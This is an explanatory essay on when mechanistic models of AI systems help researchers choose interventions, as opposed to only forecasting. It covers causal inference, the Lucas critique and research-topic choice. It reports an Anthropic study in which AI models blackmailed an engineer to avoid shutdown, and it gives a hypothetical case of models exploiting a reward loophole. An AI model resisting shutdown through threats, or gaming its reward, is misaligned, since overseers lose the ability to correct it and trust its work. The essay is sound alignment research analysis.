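# Mechanistic models in alignment research: choosing interventions versus forecasting

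## Two kinds of model and two uses for them

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and of how to notice when they do not. Researchers in the field draw on two kinds of knowledge. Some of it concerns only what AI systems do: how often they fail a test, how steeply a trend rises, what experts expect. The rest concerns how the systems work inside and why they fail. Many forecasters get good results from the first kind alone, yet a number of alignment researchers defend detailed models of the second kind, because they think a researcher needs such models to decide what to change. (The word "model" has two meanings here. An "AI model" is a trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot; a "model" without the prefix is somebody's account of how a thing works.)

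### One failure, two questions

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put AI models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several companies wrote the threat.

The blackmail rate in these tests shows that such a failure can occur, but it is not an estimate of how often it will occur in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately closed off every ethical route to the AI model's goal. When they left one open, the AI models generally took it. Anthropic knew of no case in real deployments.

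Which change would prevent a failure is a separate question, and the answer depends on the cause. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. After finding a failure, they ask how much it should change one's view of the risk in deployment, and then why the AI model acted as it did. They point out that an AI model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

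In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with three rival explanations for the blackmail case. Training meant to produce good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. The blackmail might have come from other parts of training, such as skills training. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the AI model relied on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Each explanation implies a different fix. The team concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety examples had been chat conversations in which the AI model used no software tools.

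The obvious fix, training on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the assistant behaves well, cut the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. A dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text did equally well, although it looks little like the test: a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It also gave better results on a broader assessment of behaviour.

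Training on the near-copies also meant that the blackmail test could no longer be used to forecast a model's wider behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on them, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Some of the improvement probably came not from the explanation but from black-box trials, in which researchers try a change and measure the result without a model of why it works. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data, count that iteration among the most important elements of the work, and concede that several of their findings lack a complete mechanistic explanation. Real cases tend to mix the two approaches, which is one reason the dispute over mechanistic models is hard to settle with anecdotes.

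An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to a system, its training or its use in order to alter an outcome. For example, developers can train the system on new data, change the rewards that training gives to particular outputs, alter the system's instructions, or monitor it in use and block some of its actions. A *lever* is a part of a system that people can change to alter the outcome they care about.

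A harmless case shows the difference between detecting a problem and finding where to intervene. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's AI models began to fill their metaphors with goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after one launch. Counts also gave a clue to the source, since an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the goblins. To find what to change, staff had to compare how the training rewards scored answers with and without goblins. They found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with goblins, so they removed it and filtered the training data. By then the next AI model was already in training, so OpenAI used a cruder intervention and added an instruction to suppress the goblins.

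Choosing a research project is an indirect intervention. It does not change any AI system by itself, but it determines which ways of changing AI systems researchers will look for.

### What makes a model gears-level

The alignment community's usual name for an account of a system's inner workings is a *gears-level model*. The term spread from *Gears in understanding* (2017), a post by Valentine, who was then teaching it at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. The property at issue is how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another, and Valentine offers three tests for it:

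1. Does the model make predictions, and if one of them failed, how much else could its owner infer from the failure?
2. Is it incoherent to suppose that the model is right and yet that one of its variables has some other value?
3. Could someone who forgot the value of one variable work it out again from the rest?

Suppose a closed box has one gear showing on the left and another on the right, and someone turns the left gear counterclockwise. An onlooker can't tell which way the right gear will turn, and seeing it turn reveals little more than whether the number of gears is odd or even. The onlooker's model fails all three tests. With the lid off, the onlooker can follow the chain from gear to gear and see that the right gear can turn in only one direction. If it then turned the other way, the onlooker would know that something specific was wrong, for instance that one of the gears slides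 along a track instead of rotating.

Valentine uses the box to argue that evidence about the gears is a better guide to the truth than evidence about what others believe. Suppose Joe looks inside and reports the direction that the visible gears rule out. Either Joe is wrong or the onlooker's picture of the gears is, however many people agree with Joe. The argument is sound when the gears are in plain view, but alignment researchers seldom see their subject that clearly. Someone who has misread the gears will also feel just as entitled to ignore other people's opinions. Valentine allows for this by treating accuracy as a separate virtue: a model can have tightly connected parts and still be false.

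John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the idea a firmer criterion in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He describes a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Teams use a large record of how the wheel moved when people turned the crank to build an algorithm that predicts the wheel's motion very precisely. But a box with three gears and a box with five could produce the same motion for every turn of the crank, and the algorithm would fit both perfectly without distinguishing them. A gears-level model includes a claim about what is inside the box. If it implies three gears and someone opens the box and finds five, the model is wrong, even if all its predictions about the wheel were correct.

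A gears-level model, or *mechanistic model*, is a set of claims about a system's inner parts that could be proved wrong by looking inside. *Black-box evidence* is evidence about what a system does, but not about its parts. It includes trends, base rates, test results, and expert opinion given without the reasons behind it.

Wentworth concedes that someone who only cares about the wheel may not need to know what is inside the box if there is plenty of data and conditions are stable. That knowledge becomes useful when conditions change. If every record comes from a crank turned by hand, the algorithm has no basis for predicting what happens when someone attaches a motor. Or the box may have a switch on top, which nobody has ever thrown, that disconnects the gears. No amount of past data reveals what the switch does, but a person who has seen the inside can tell at once. The example is important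 in this debate because throwing the switch is a pure case of intervention.

Black-box evidence can contribute to a gears-level model. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases. As Wentworth recounts, the physicist E. T. Jaynes later combined those records with knowledge of how people make dice, and inferred that one die was slightly too short along the axis between the faces 3 and 4. Jaynes could infer this physical detail from records of behaviour alone because he already knew a great deal about dice, and anyone who found the die could check his conclusion with calipers. A researcher with weaker background knowledge could fit many incompatible accounts of the parts to the same kind of data.

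By this standard the explanation of the blackmail result is partly gears-level. The claim that the safety training held few examples with tools is about a component that anyone with access to the data could inspect. The claim that the AI model "fell back" on older patterns is about the network itself, but Kutasov and colleagues tested it through behaviour rather than by examining the network's internals. They found, for example, that misconduct in one scenario was markedly more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits the explanation.

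People who use the term "gears-level" disagree about whether it is a matter of degree. Valentine describes a spectrum from a scatter of unconnected facts to an axiomatic system, with knowledge of one's own mother somewhere in between. Wentworth holds that the distinction is binary, according to a contributor to *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?*, a December 2021 discussion on the web forum LessWrong. The argument for a binary distinction is that dividing a system into even two parts allows predictions that an undivided black box does not, such as what happens when only one part breaks. Another participant argued that the distinction is a matter of degree in practice, and that every gear is itself a black box. For example, one can reason about how a gear's teeth mesh without knowing the physics that keeps metal solid.

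The two positions are compatible. A model either makes a refutable claim about parts or it doesn't, but models that do can differ in how many such claims they make and how firmly those claims constrain each other. For someone choosing an intervention, these differences of degree matter more than the yes-or-no question. The three explanations of the blackmail result divided training into only a few large pieces, which was enough to tell the candidate repairs apart. A claim about individual circuits in the network would have been more detailed but not necessarily more useful.

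### Inside views and outside views

The older terms *inside view* and *outside view* partly overlap with this distinction and cause much confusion. In forecasting research, the inside view is a prediction built from the details of one case, and the outside view, also known as reference class forecasting, is a judgment from the record of similar past cases. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the contrast to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo and illustrates it with a team designing an academic curriculum. One can estimate how long the work will take by studying the curriculum and the people on the team, or by finding out how long earlier teams took. People who favor relying on the outside view usually cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments made the terms popular.

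Alignment researchers often use "inside view" differently, to mean a person's own detailed understanding of why a problem matters and what would help. They urge newcomers to form one instead of deferring to people who seem to know better.

| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting research | A prediction from the details of the case | A judgment from similar past cases |
| Alignment community | One's own understanding of the reasons | Trust in the opinion of experts |

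A view can be an outside view in one row's sense and an inside view in the other's. A student who adopts an expert's opinion takes an outside view in the second sense, even if the expert formed that opinion from a detailed mechanistic model, which is an inside view in the first sense. Someone who collects base rates and works out a forecast alone takes an outside view in the first sense but doesn't defer to anybody. So evidence that past cases predict well is not, by itself, evidence that deference does. *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022) defends deference separately. It suggests taking a majority vote of five leading alignment researchers, or picking one of the five at random and believing everything that person believes, and predicts that either method would be more accurate than the vast majority of inside views. That is a guess about accuracy, and it doesn't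 settle what the student should do in the laboratory.

Abram Demski complained in *Gears Level & Policy Level* (2017) that people pick whichever reference class suits their case, and that the label "inside view" makes careful modelling sound naive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people had meant by each. "Outside view" had been used for reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, surveys of experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. "Inside view" had been used for gears-level models, but also for any model at all, vivid imagination, and deference to a few trusted people. One well-known forecast of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

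Kokotajlo's main objection is that calling several methods the "outside view" lends the credibility of one to the others. The research supports reference classes, which by his rough estimate are involved in only a fifth of the uses of the term. Someone who dismisses an idea as weird and calls this the outside view makes the dismissal seem better supported than it is. Kokotajlo does not reject any of the methods, but he wants people to say which one they used, whether a reference class, a trend, an analogy or a wild guess.

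A critical reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a concept, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder rule sensible but stood by the stronger one. Another reader saw a real distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, and thought the old labels suited it well. The distinction survives the criticism, but "black-box evidence" and "gears-level model" are better terms for it because neither implies that one kind of reasoning is more scientific or that the other is more independent-minded.

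### The two claims

In a second post, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth argues for using mechanistic models to choose interventions. For example, a company that refinances car loans and wants more customers can test hundreds of advertisements and keep whichever draws the most clicks, or it can study who takes out car loans and what happens to them. The tests are cheaper, and their results are useful immediately. But they can only compare advertisements that somebody thought to write, and the company has to repeat them whenever the audience changes. Studying the borrowers costs more and takes longer to be useful, but it may suggest an offer that nobody had considered. Wentworth grants that this kind of study is often too expensive.

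In alignment, the first claim is therefore that mechanistic models are worth having for choosing interventions, even if they produce worse forecasts than trends, base rates and expert opinion. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, makes a related argument about choosing what to work on. The first claim would be wrong if black-box trials led to equally good interventions with less effort, or if mechanistic models seldom helped researchers find interventions that worked.

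The second claim is that researchers who act on mechanistic models without *validation*, meaning checking them against evidence that could have shown them to be wrong, risk wasted or even harmful work. The same tight connections that let a person infer one part of a model from another also spread mistakes. Someone who miscounts the gears in a chain by one will get the direction of the last gear wrong and be just as confident. The first turn of the crank exposes this error in a gearbox, but a research agenda may run for years before a comparable test.

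## Why a model that forecasts worse can choose better

A forecaster needs to know how often a failure occurs, but someone choosing an intervention needs to know how often it would occur if a particular part of the system were changed. Data from the unaltered system may not be enough to determine this. Causal theory makes the distinction precise and shows how someone can forecast poorly and still choose the right intervention.

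### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates *seeing* from *doing*. Let X be some feature of a system and Y an outcome. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y among the cases where someone observes X. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note based on Pearl's book *Causality*, illustrates seeing with the question of what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, and doing with the question of whether an aspirin will cure a headache.

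The two probabilities can support opposite choices. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invent a disease to which a quarter of the population is naturally resistant. A drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with that symptom. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. These figures would mislead an official deciding whether to treat everyone, because only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. Survival is higher under the doctors' usual practice, at 44%, because they mostly treat the people the drug helps.

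The records in this story are accurate. They predict very well who will survive, as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way.

### A loophole and a warning sign

An invented example from AI training shows what this means for someone choosing a fix. A company carries out many training runs, each producing one AI model. In 40% of the runs the reward has a loophole, meaning that the AI model can score well without doing the task. The AI model misbehaves in 50% of the runs with the loophole and in 5% of the runs without it, so the overall rate is

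0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd phrase in the AI model's output, appears in every run with the loophole and in no others, but causes nothing. In the records, the sign and the loophole predict misbehaviour equally well, since misbehaviour follows in 50% of the runs with the sign and 5% of the runs without it. Only an intervention can distinguish them. If the company suppresses the phrase, the overall rate of misbehaviour stays at 23%, but closing the loophole lowers it to 5%.

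Suppose three researchers forecast how often the model misbehaves. One knows only the past average and forecasts 23% for every run. Another thinks the sign causes the misbehaviour, and forecasts 50% when it appears and 5% when it does not. The third has correctly identified the loophole but believes that it leads to misbehaviour in 90% of cases, when the true figure is 50%. The third researcher's overall forecast is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%, which is much further from the truth than the past average.

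The table scores their forecasts by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for misbehaviour, 0 for none), averaged over the runs. A lower score is better.

| Basis of the forecast | Overall forecast | Mean squared error | Fix chosen | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 23% | 0.177 | None | 23% |
| The sign is the cause | 23% | 0.129 | Suppress the sign | 23% |
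| The loophole is the cause, effect overstated | 39% | 0.193 | Close the loophole | 5% |

The researcher with the worst forecasts picks the fix that works. If the company had hired the one with the best forecasting record, it would have ended up with a worthless fix.

The third researcher's error does no harm because the choice depends only on which option is best. Believing that the loophole raises the rate of misbehaviour by any amount would have led to the same decision. The error would matter if closing the loophole were expensive. The researcher expects the rate to fall by 34 percentage points, but it falls by 18. If the repair were worth its price only for a fall of 25 points or more, the company would pay for a repair that wasn't worth it. So a mechanistic model can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and still be useful, provided that it identifies the right thing to change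 and the decision isn't close.

Tests of AI planners offer some evidence, beyond invented examples, that more accurate predictions do not always lead to better choices. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a platform for testing "world models", learned simulators that an AI system uses to predict the results of its actions before choosing among them. On a task called Push-T, the size of the simulator's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether a plan worked, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in conditions far from those of training. The comparison does not show why the successful plans worked, so it is not evidence that causal knowledge made the difference.

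### What observation cannot settle

No amount of observational data removes the problem. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any set of causal mechanisms, another set would generate exactly the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. This result is part of their *causal hierarchy theorem*, which also covers a third kind of question, about what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently. Experiments almost always leave some of those questions open too. Here "almost always" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

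Two imaginary worlds illustrate the gap between seeing and doing. In both, half of the patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. In the first world, the treatment does nothing. In the second, a quarter of the patients would recover only if they took it, but none of them happens to take it. Treating everyone in the second world would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. A statistician with unlimited records from one of these worlds could not tell which one they came from. Wentworth's gearbox, with the switch that nobody has thrown, has the same structure.

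Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, researchers can often learn causes from observation by adding assumptions about the mechanisms, and much of their chapter explains how. A little mechanistic knowledge may be enough. In the loophole example, someone who knew that the odd phrase appears only at the end of a run, after any misbehaviour, could rule it out as the cause without an experiment.

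The theorem shows that choosing an intervention takes causal knowledge, which can come from trials or from an understanding of the parts. It concerns passive observation, which covers trends, base rates and the results of tests on unaltered systems, so it doesn't favour gears-level models over every kind of black-box evidence. A randomised trial is black-box evidence too, and it measures P(Y|do(X)) directly. The company could suppress the phrase in a random half of its runs, see 23% in both halves, and drop the idea without learning about the loophole.

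### When the intervention changes the pattern

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s. Their large statistical models forecast the economy well over short periods, and they also used these models to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the models forecast well but rejected their use for comparing policies. He argued that the features behind successful short-term forecasts are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

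His argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*. A model of this kind calculates the next state of the economy from its present state, the current policy, random shocks and coefficients that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, economists change the policy in the model and keep the coefficients fixed. But the coefficients summarise how firms and households make decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the coefficients too.

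Lucas works this through for the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Each supplier in his example sees the price of its own product but not the general level of prices. When that price rises, the supplier can't tell whether its product is more in demand or whether all prices are going up. It guesses that both are partly true, and produces somewhat more. In simplified form, output is

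y = k × (inflation − expected inflation) + normal output,

where k is the strength of the suppliers' response. As long as average inflation is steady, so is expected inflation, and the data show a reliable trade-off in which more inflation goes with more output. A forecaster can use it with success. But suppose that a government reads the curve as a menu and raises inflation for good. Suppliers come to expect the higher rate, the bracket averages zero again, and the lasting gain in output is nil.

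Lucas also offered an explanation for why the forecasts were good. Practitioners kept refitting their equations, and when recent forecasts had run too high, they lowered the next one by the average error. That amounts to treating the coefficients as numbers that drift at random. A model with drifting coefficients can forecast the next few quarters accurately even though its long-run predictions for any given policy have infinite variance and so carry no information. These adjustments improved the forecasts without making the model a better guide to policy.

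Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy if the government announced it as a rule and people understood it, because they could work out people's response with a model of how people decide. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of a string of unannounced, improvised measures. Central banks later adopted models built on his approach. Economists remained divided on how much his critique matters in practice. Marcellino and Salmon observed in 2001 that some accepted it almost without question while many others ignored it.

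The blackmail test is a rough parallel in AI. It stopped being a guide to wider behaviour once developers trained on near-copies of it. As far as anyone knows, expectations weren't involved, but in both cases a pattern in past data held only while nobody acted on it.

### What it takes to cope with many changes

Lucas's argument concerns one kind of system. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more general result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that performs well under changed conditions must have learned a causal model.

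Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment and makes a decision, which earns a payoff. The environment then changes through *local interventions*, which might, for example, fix a variable at some value or shift it by a constant amount, regardless of the other variables. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible policy's. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has zero regret under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the whole network of causes that affect the payoff, including causes the agent never observes.

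The proof works by asking the agent for its decision when one change is applied with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. As p varies, the best decision flips at some value. That value measures how the two changes affect the payoff, and enough of these measurements determine the strength of every causal link. If the agent is good but not perfect, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and it may miss weak links.

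Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received the same treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to learn its effects. To judge who is at high risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The converse also holds. Someone with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision after any such change, and small errors in the model's probabilities cause proportionately small losses. This is consistent with the loophole example, although the theorem doesn't cover errors as large as giving 90% instead of 50%.

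How much this supports the case for mechanistic models in alignment depends on the assumptions:

- The best decision has to depend on the state of the environment. Otherwise one fixed habit would always do.
- The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned a less complete model.
- The agent adapts without retraining. One that can learn by trial and error in the new conditions is outside the theorem.
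- The decision must not affect the payoff by altering the environment. Classifying an image qualifies, but steering a robot does not.

The last condition fits alignment research poorly, because a researcher who intervenes on an AI system changes the thing that determines the outcome. Richens and Everitt thought the condition mainly simplified their proofs and expected others to remove it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which also treats changed conditions as interventions on a causal model, cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning without this condition. A related paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), concerns agents that face new goals instead of new environments. Its result does not cover short-sighted agents, which don't need a world model.

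Two features of the result limit its use in this debate. First, it concerns information that someone could extract from the agent's decisions, so the agent need not be able to state its model or even know that it has one. The result could apply to an experienced engineer with good instincts and no theory. Second, the exemption for trial and error is large, since researchers who can test a fix in the new conditions don't have to foresee its effect.

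### Decisions that need only a forecast

Many decisions don't require a way to change the outcome being forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two people thinking about rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella won't affect the weather, so this person needs to know only the chance of rain.

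They put the contrast into an equation. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and V the payoff. Then the value of doing slightly more of a is

dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The term ∂V/∂a is the direct benefit of the action. Calculating it requires a forecast of Y, because the benefit depends on Y. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. The term ∂Y/∂a is the effect of the action on the outcome, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. This effect is zero for the umbrella, while a rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. Most real decisions involve both a direct benefit and an effect on the outcome.

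Their practical example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to arrive, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a statistical model on the insurance records of about 65,000 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth the model rated riskiest. In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of medium risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would also postpone surgery for some 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived. This decision doesn't require knowing why a patient is likely to die.

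The returns on better forecasts can be very large. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on prediction algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each would bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They saw this as a reason to develop many more such algorithms and evaluate them carefully, but did not recommend that governments roll them out.

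The company with the loophole also faces umbrella decisions, such as which runs to inspect by hand. Inspecting only the 40% of runs in which the warning sign appears would catch 87% of the misbehaviour. Suppressing the sign would therefore do harm, because the misbehaviour would continue and the inspectors would no longer know where to look. The researcher who forecasts 39% would mislead the company on decisions like these. If the company should pay for a costly safeguard only when the rate exceeds 30%, this researcher would buy it unnecessarily.

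In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz defend purely predictive models against critics who want causal methods everywhere. They point out that causal methods often rest on assumptions that nobody can check in a setting as messy as public health. But they find that predictive models work best on narrow, routine tasks where people already know the right intervention. An alarm that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care is useful because the doctor who hears it knows what to do next.

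In one of their cases, the remedy is unknown. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on records from about 250,000 emergency visits to predict which patients would test positive for a blocked artery. Comparing its predictions with the doctors' decisions revealed that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. This valuable finding counted against an obvious policy, paying hospitals to test less, because that would cut tests for both groups. But it did not supply a better policy. Grote and Buchholz conclude that the model's main remaining use is to advise doctors directly, and that repairing the system's incentives may require causal methods after all.

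In much of alignment research, researchers can often detect a failure well before anyone knows which intervention works.

### What a trial costs

Researchers can find an unknown remedy through black-box trials, so a mechanistic model has to provide something that trials do not. For example, it can shorten the list of fixes to try.

Suppose the company has 20 candidate fixes, of which only closing the loophole works. It tries each one in a separate group of runs and compares the result with a control group. To tell a rate of 23% from one of 5%, it needs about 57 runs in each group. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction if there is none. Testing all 20 fixes takes 21 groups, including the control, or about 1,200 runs. A researcher who uses a mechanistic model to cut the list to three needs only four groups,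 or about 230 runs.

With 19 useless fixes on the long list and a 5% error rate, there is also a fair chance that one of them will look helpful by luck. A standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the number of runs needed to roughly 2,300 for the list of 20 and about 300 for the list of three.

Better experimental design can make up much of the difference without any theory. If the fixes don't interfere with one another, the company can apply ten at once, see whether the rate falls, and keep halving the group that contains the fix that works. Five rounds and a control take about 340 runs, although a mistake in any round spoils the later ones. So the saving from a good model depends on how many candidates there are, whether researchers can combine them, and what a run costs. Researchers can easily run 1,200 short conversations with a chatbot, but they can't fully train a large AI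 model even 230 times. Wentworth weighs costs in a similar way when comparing models to capital investments.

The shortlist also has to contain the right fix. If the model has led the researcher to three useless candidates, the trials will show it, and the company can test the other 17 against the same control group. The total is still about 1,200 runs, so the false model has wasted little beyond the time spent building it. Someone who skips the trials and applies the favoured fix does much more harm, because the misbehaviour continues at 23% while everyone believes it has stopped.

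A mechanistic model can also offer guidance where nobody can run the trial. Some failures are too rare to test this way. If the rates were a hundred times lower, 0.23% and 0.05%, each group would need about 6,800 runs instead of 57. Other failures are too dangerous to provoke, or would appear only in AI systems that do not exist yet. Records of past behaviour are of limited help in such cases. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that act on an internal model of the world and derive bounds on how they will behave in environments where nobody has observed them. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

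A false model is also hardest to expose in these cases. If the company could not run trials, it would have to judge between the researcher who blames the loophole and the one who blames the sign by their forecasts alone, and the one who is wrong makes better forecasts.

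## Research taste and the choice of what to work on

A company can try twenty fixes on separate groups of training runs and keep the one that works, but a researcher choosing a topic gets one trial, which may last years, and never sees how the other topics would have gone. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team, thinks researchers benefit from having their own detailed model when they make this choice, even if their beliefs are less accurate than an expert's.

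### Alice, Bob and two topics

Shah quoted the argument in 2022 in a reply to Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks and had written that people overrate inside views. Shah's argument uses two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice is an expert in alignment. Bob is new to the field, trusts her, and asks what would be most valuable to work on. She answers "robustness", which means getting AI systems to behave well on unfamiliar inputs, including inputs designed to fool them.

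Alice has a detailed model of how AI systems might cause harm and a sketch of what might prevent it, but Bob hears only the word "robustness". If he starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably make networks more robust in a way Alice didn't have in mind. The result may be useless for alignment, because her judgment took account of many constraints he doesn't know about. Shah advises Bob to first work out for himself how progress on robustness would reduce the risk. Senior researchers can tell him what to think about, but he shouldn't simply adopt their beliefs.

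Suppose that after this thinking Bob comes to favour impact regularization, which means penalising an AI system for large side effects on its surroundings. Shah says that if Bob had to bet on whether he or Alice was right, he should probably bet on Alice, because she has more experience. But Bob should still choose impact regularization as his project. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, since he doesn't share Alice's model, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularization. Progress on robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up the difference, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

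### How far the numbers can move

Let A be the value of progress on Alice's topic and B the value of progress on Bob's. Bob does better with his own topic when

(chance of progress on his topic) × B > (chance of progress on hers) × A,

which is the same as saying that A/B is smaller than the ratio of the two chances. Shah's figures put that ratio at 50. They are guesses that he chose to make a point, and two changes to them can reverse the conclusion.

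Bob's 50% chance of useful work may not allow for the possibility that impact regularization doesn't matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that his model is wrong and his project is worthless however well it goes. His chance of useful work then falls to 5%, and the break-even point falls from 50 to 5. If Alice also mentors Bob, he can use her model, and his chance of useful work on her topic might rise from 1% to 20%. With both changes, Bob should choose his own topic only if progress on robustness is worth less than a quarter as much as progress on impact regularization would be if his model were right.

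| Assumptions | Chance on Bob's topic | Chance on Alice's topic | Bob's topic wins if A/B is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's figures | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Bob's model is probably wrong (illustration) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Alice mentors Bob (illustration) | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Both changes (illustration) | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |

In the same reply, Shah said he should probably edit the passage to mention that Bob could carry out Alice's research agenda if she were around to mentor him, and that this would probably do more direct good than either of the other options. His argument therefore applies mainly to people who work without close supervision. A newcomer who joins an expert's project can use the expert's mechanistic model without first building one.

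Alice's opinion still matters to Bob if he works alone, because it is evidence about A/B. If she persuades him that robustness is ten times as valuable, then on Shah's figures he should stay with his own topic, but he should switch to hers if his model is probably wrong. Expert opinion helps him judge what progress would be worth, while his own model affects his chance of making any. He needs to estimate both honestly, and he is worst placed to judge the chance that his model is wrong, because a false model can still suggest experiments whose results look like progress.

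### What Nanda conceded

Nanda argued that inside views, the views people form for themselves, are an unreliable guide to the truth. He wrote that such a view feels like a plain description of the world, yet many people hold compelling inside views that contradict one another. He also thought it impractical to work everything out from first principles. Forecasting when AGI will arrive, for example, involves economics, AI hardware, international relations and several other subjects, and he guessed that nobody was close to being an expert in all of them.

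Shah agreed about first principles but objected that people should form inside views mainly to do better research. In support, he quoted Nanda himself, who had written in an earlier post, *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), that good research takes good intuitions and *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers rely on this taste for many small decisions every day.

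In the same passage, Nanda distinguished taste from knowing whether a research agenda is useful. He pointed out that pure mathematicians need taste too, and that some good AI safety research does nothing to reduce the risk. Taste would make Bob more likely to make progress on impact regularization, but it wouldn't help him judge whether that progress was useful.

Nanda had also imagined a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. He would give each a 10% chance of being right, but he expected to get much more done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on that agenda, even if only one of the ten is right.

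Whether he is correct depends on how results grow with effort. Dividing a career equally among the ten agendas guarantees that a tenth of it goes to the right one, while picking one agenda gives a 10% chance that the whole career does. If results are proportional to effort, the expected value is the same. Picking one is better if ten years on a single agenda yield more than ten times as much as one year, which is plausible when an agenda takes years to learn.

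In this example the researcher works from a mechanistic model without believing it. The work is wasted nine times out of ten, which a field can tolerate if other people choose the other nine agendas. So Nanda thinks that basically every AI safety researcher with ideas for an agenda should get funding, including those whose agendas he considers worthless. An individual researcher has to work for years from a model without forgetting that it is probably false.

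Replying to Shah, Nanda agreed that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, however accurate it is, and said he had understated this. He had also been writing for people deciding whether to enter the field, and for those in policy, operations and community building, who often felt the same pressure to form one. Shah thought that group only needed to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

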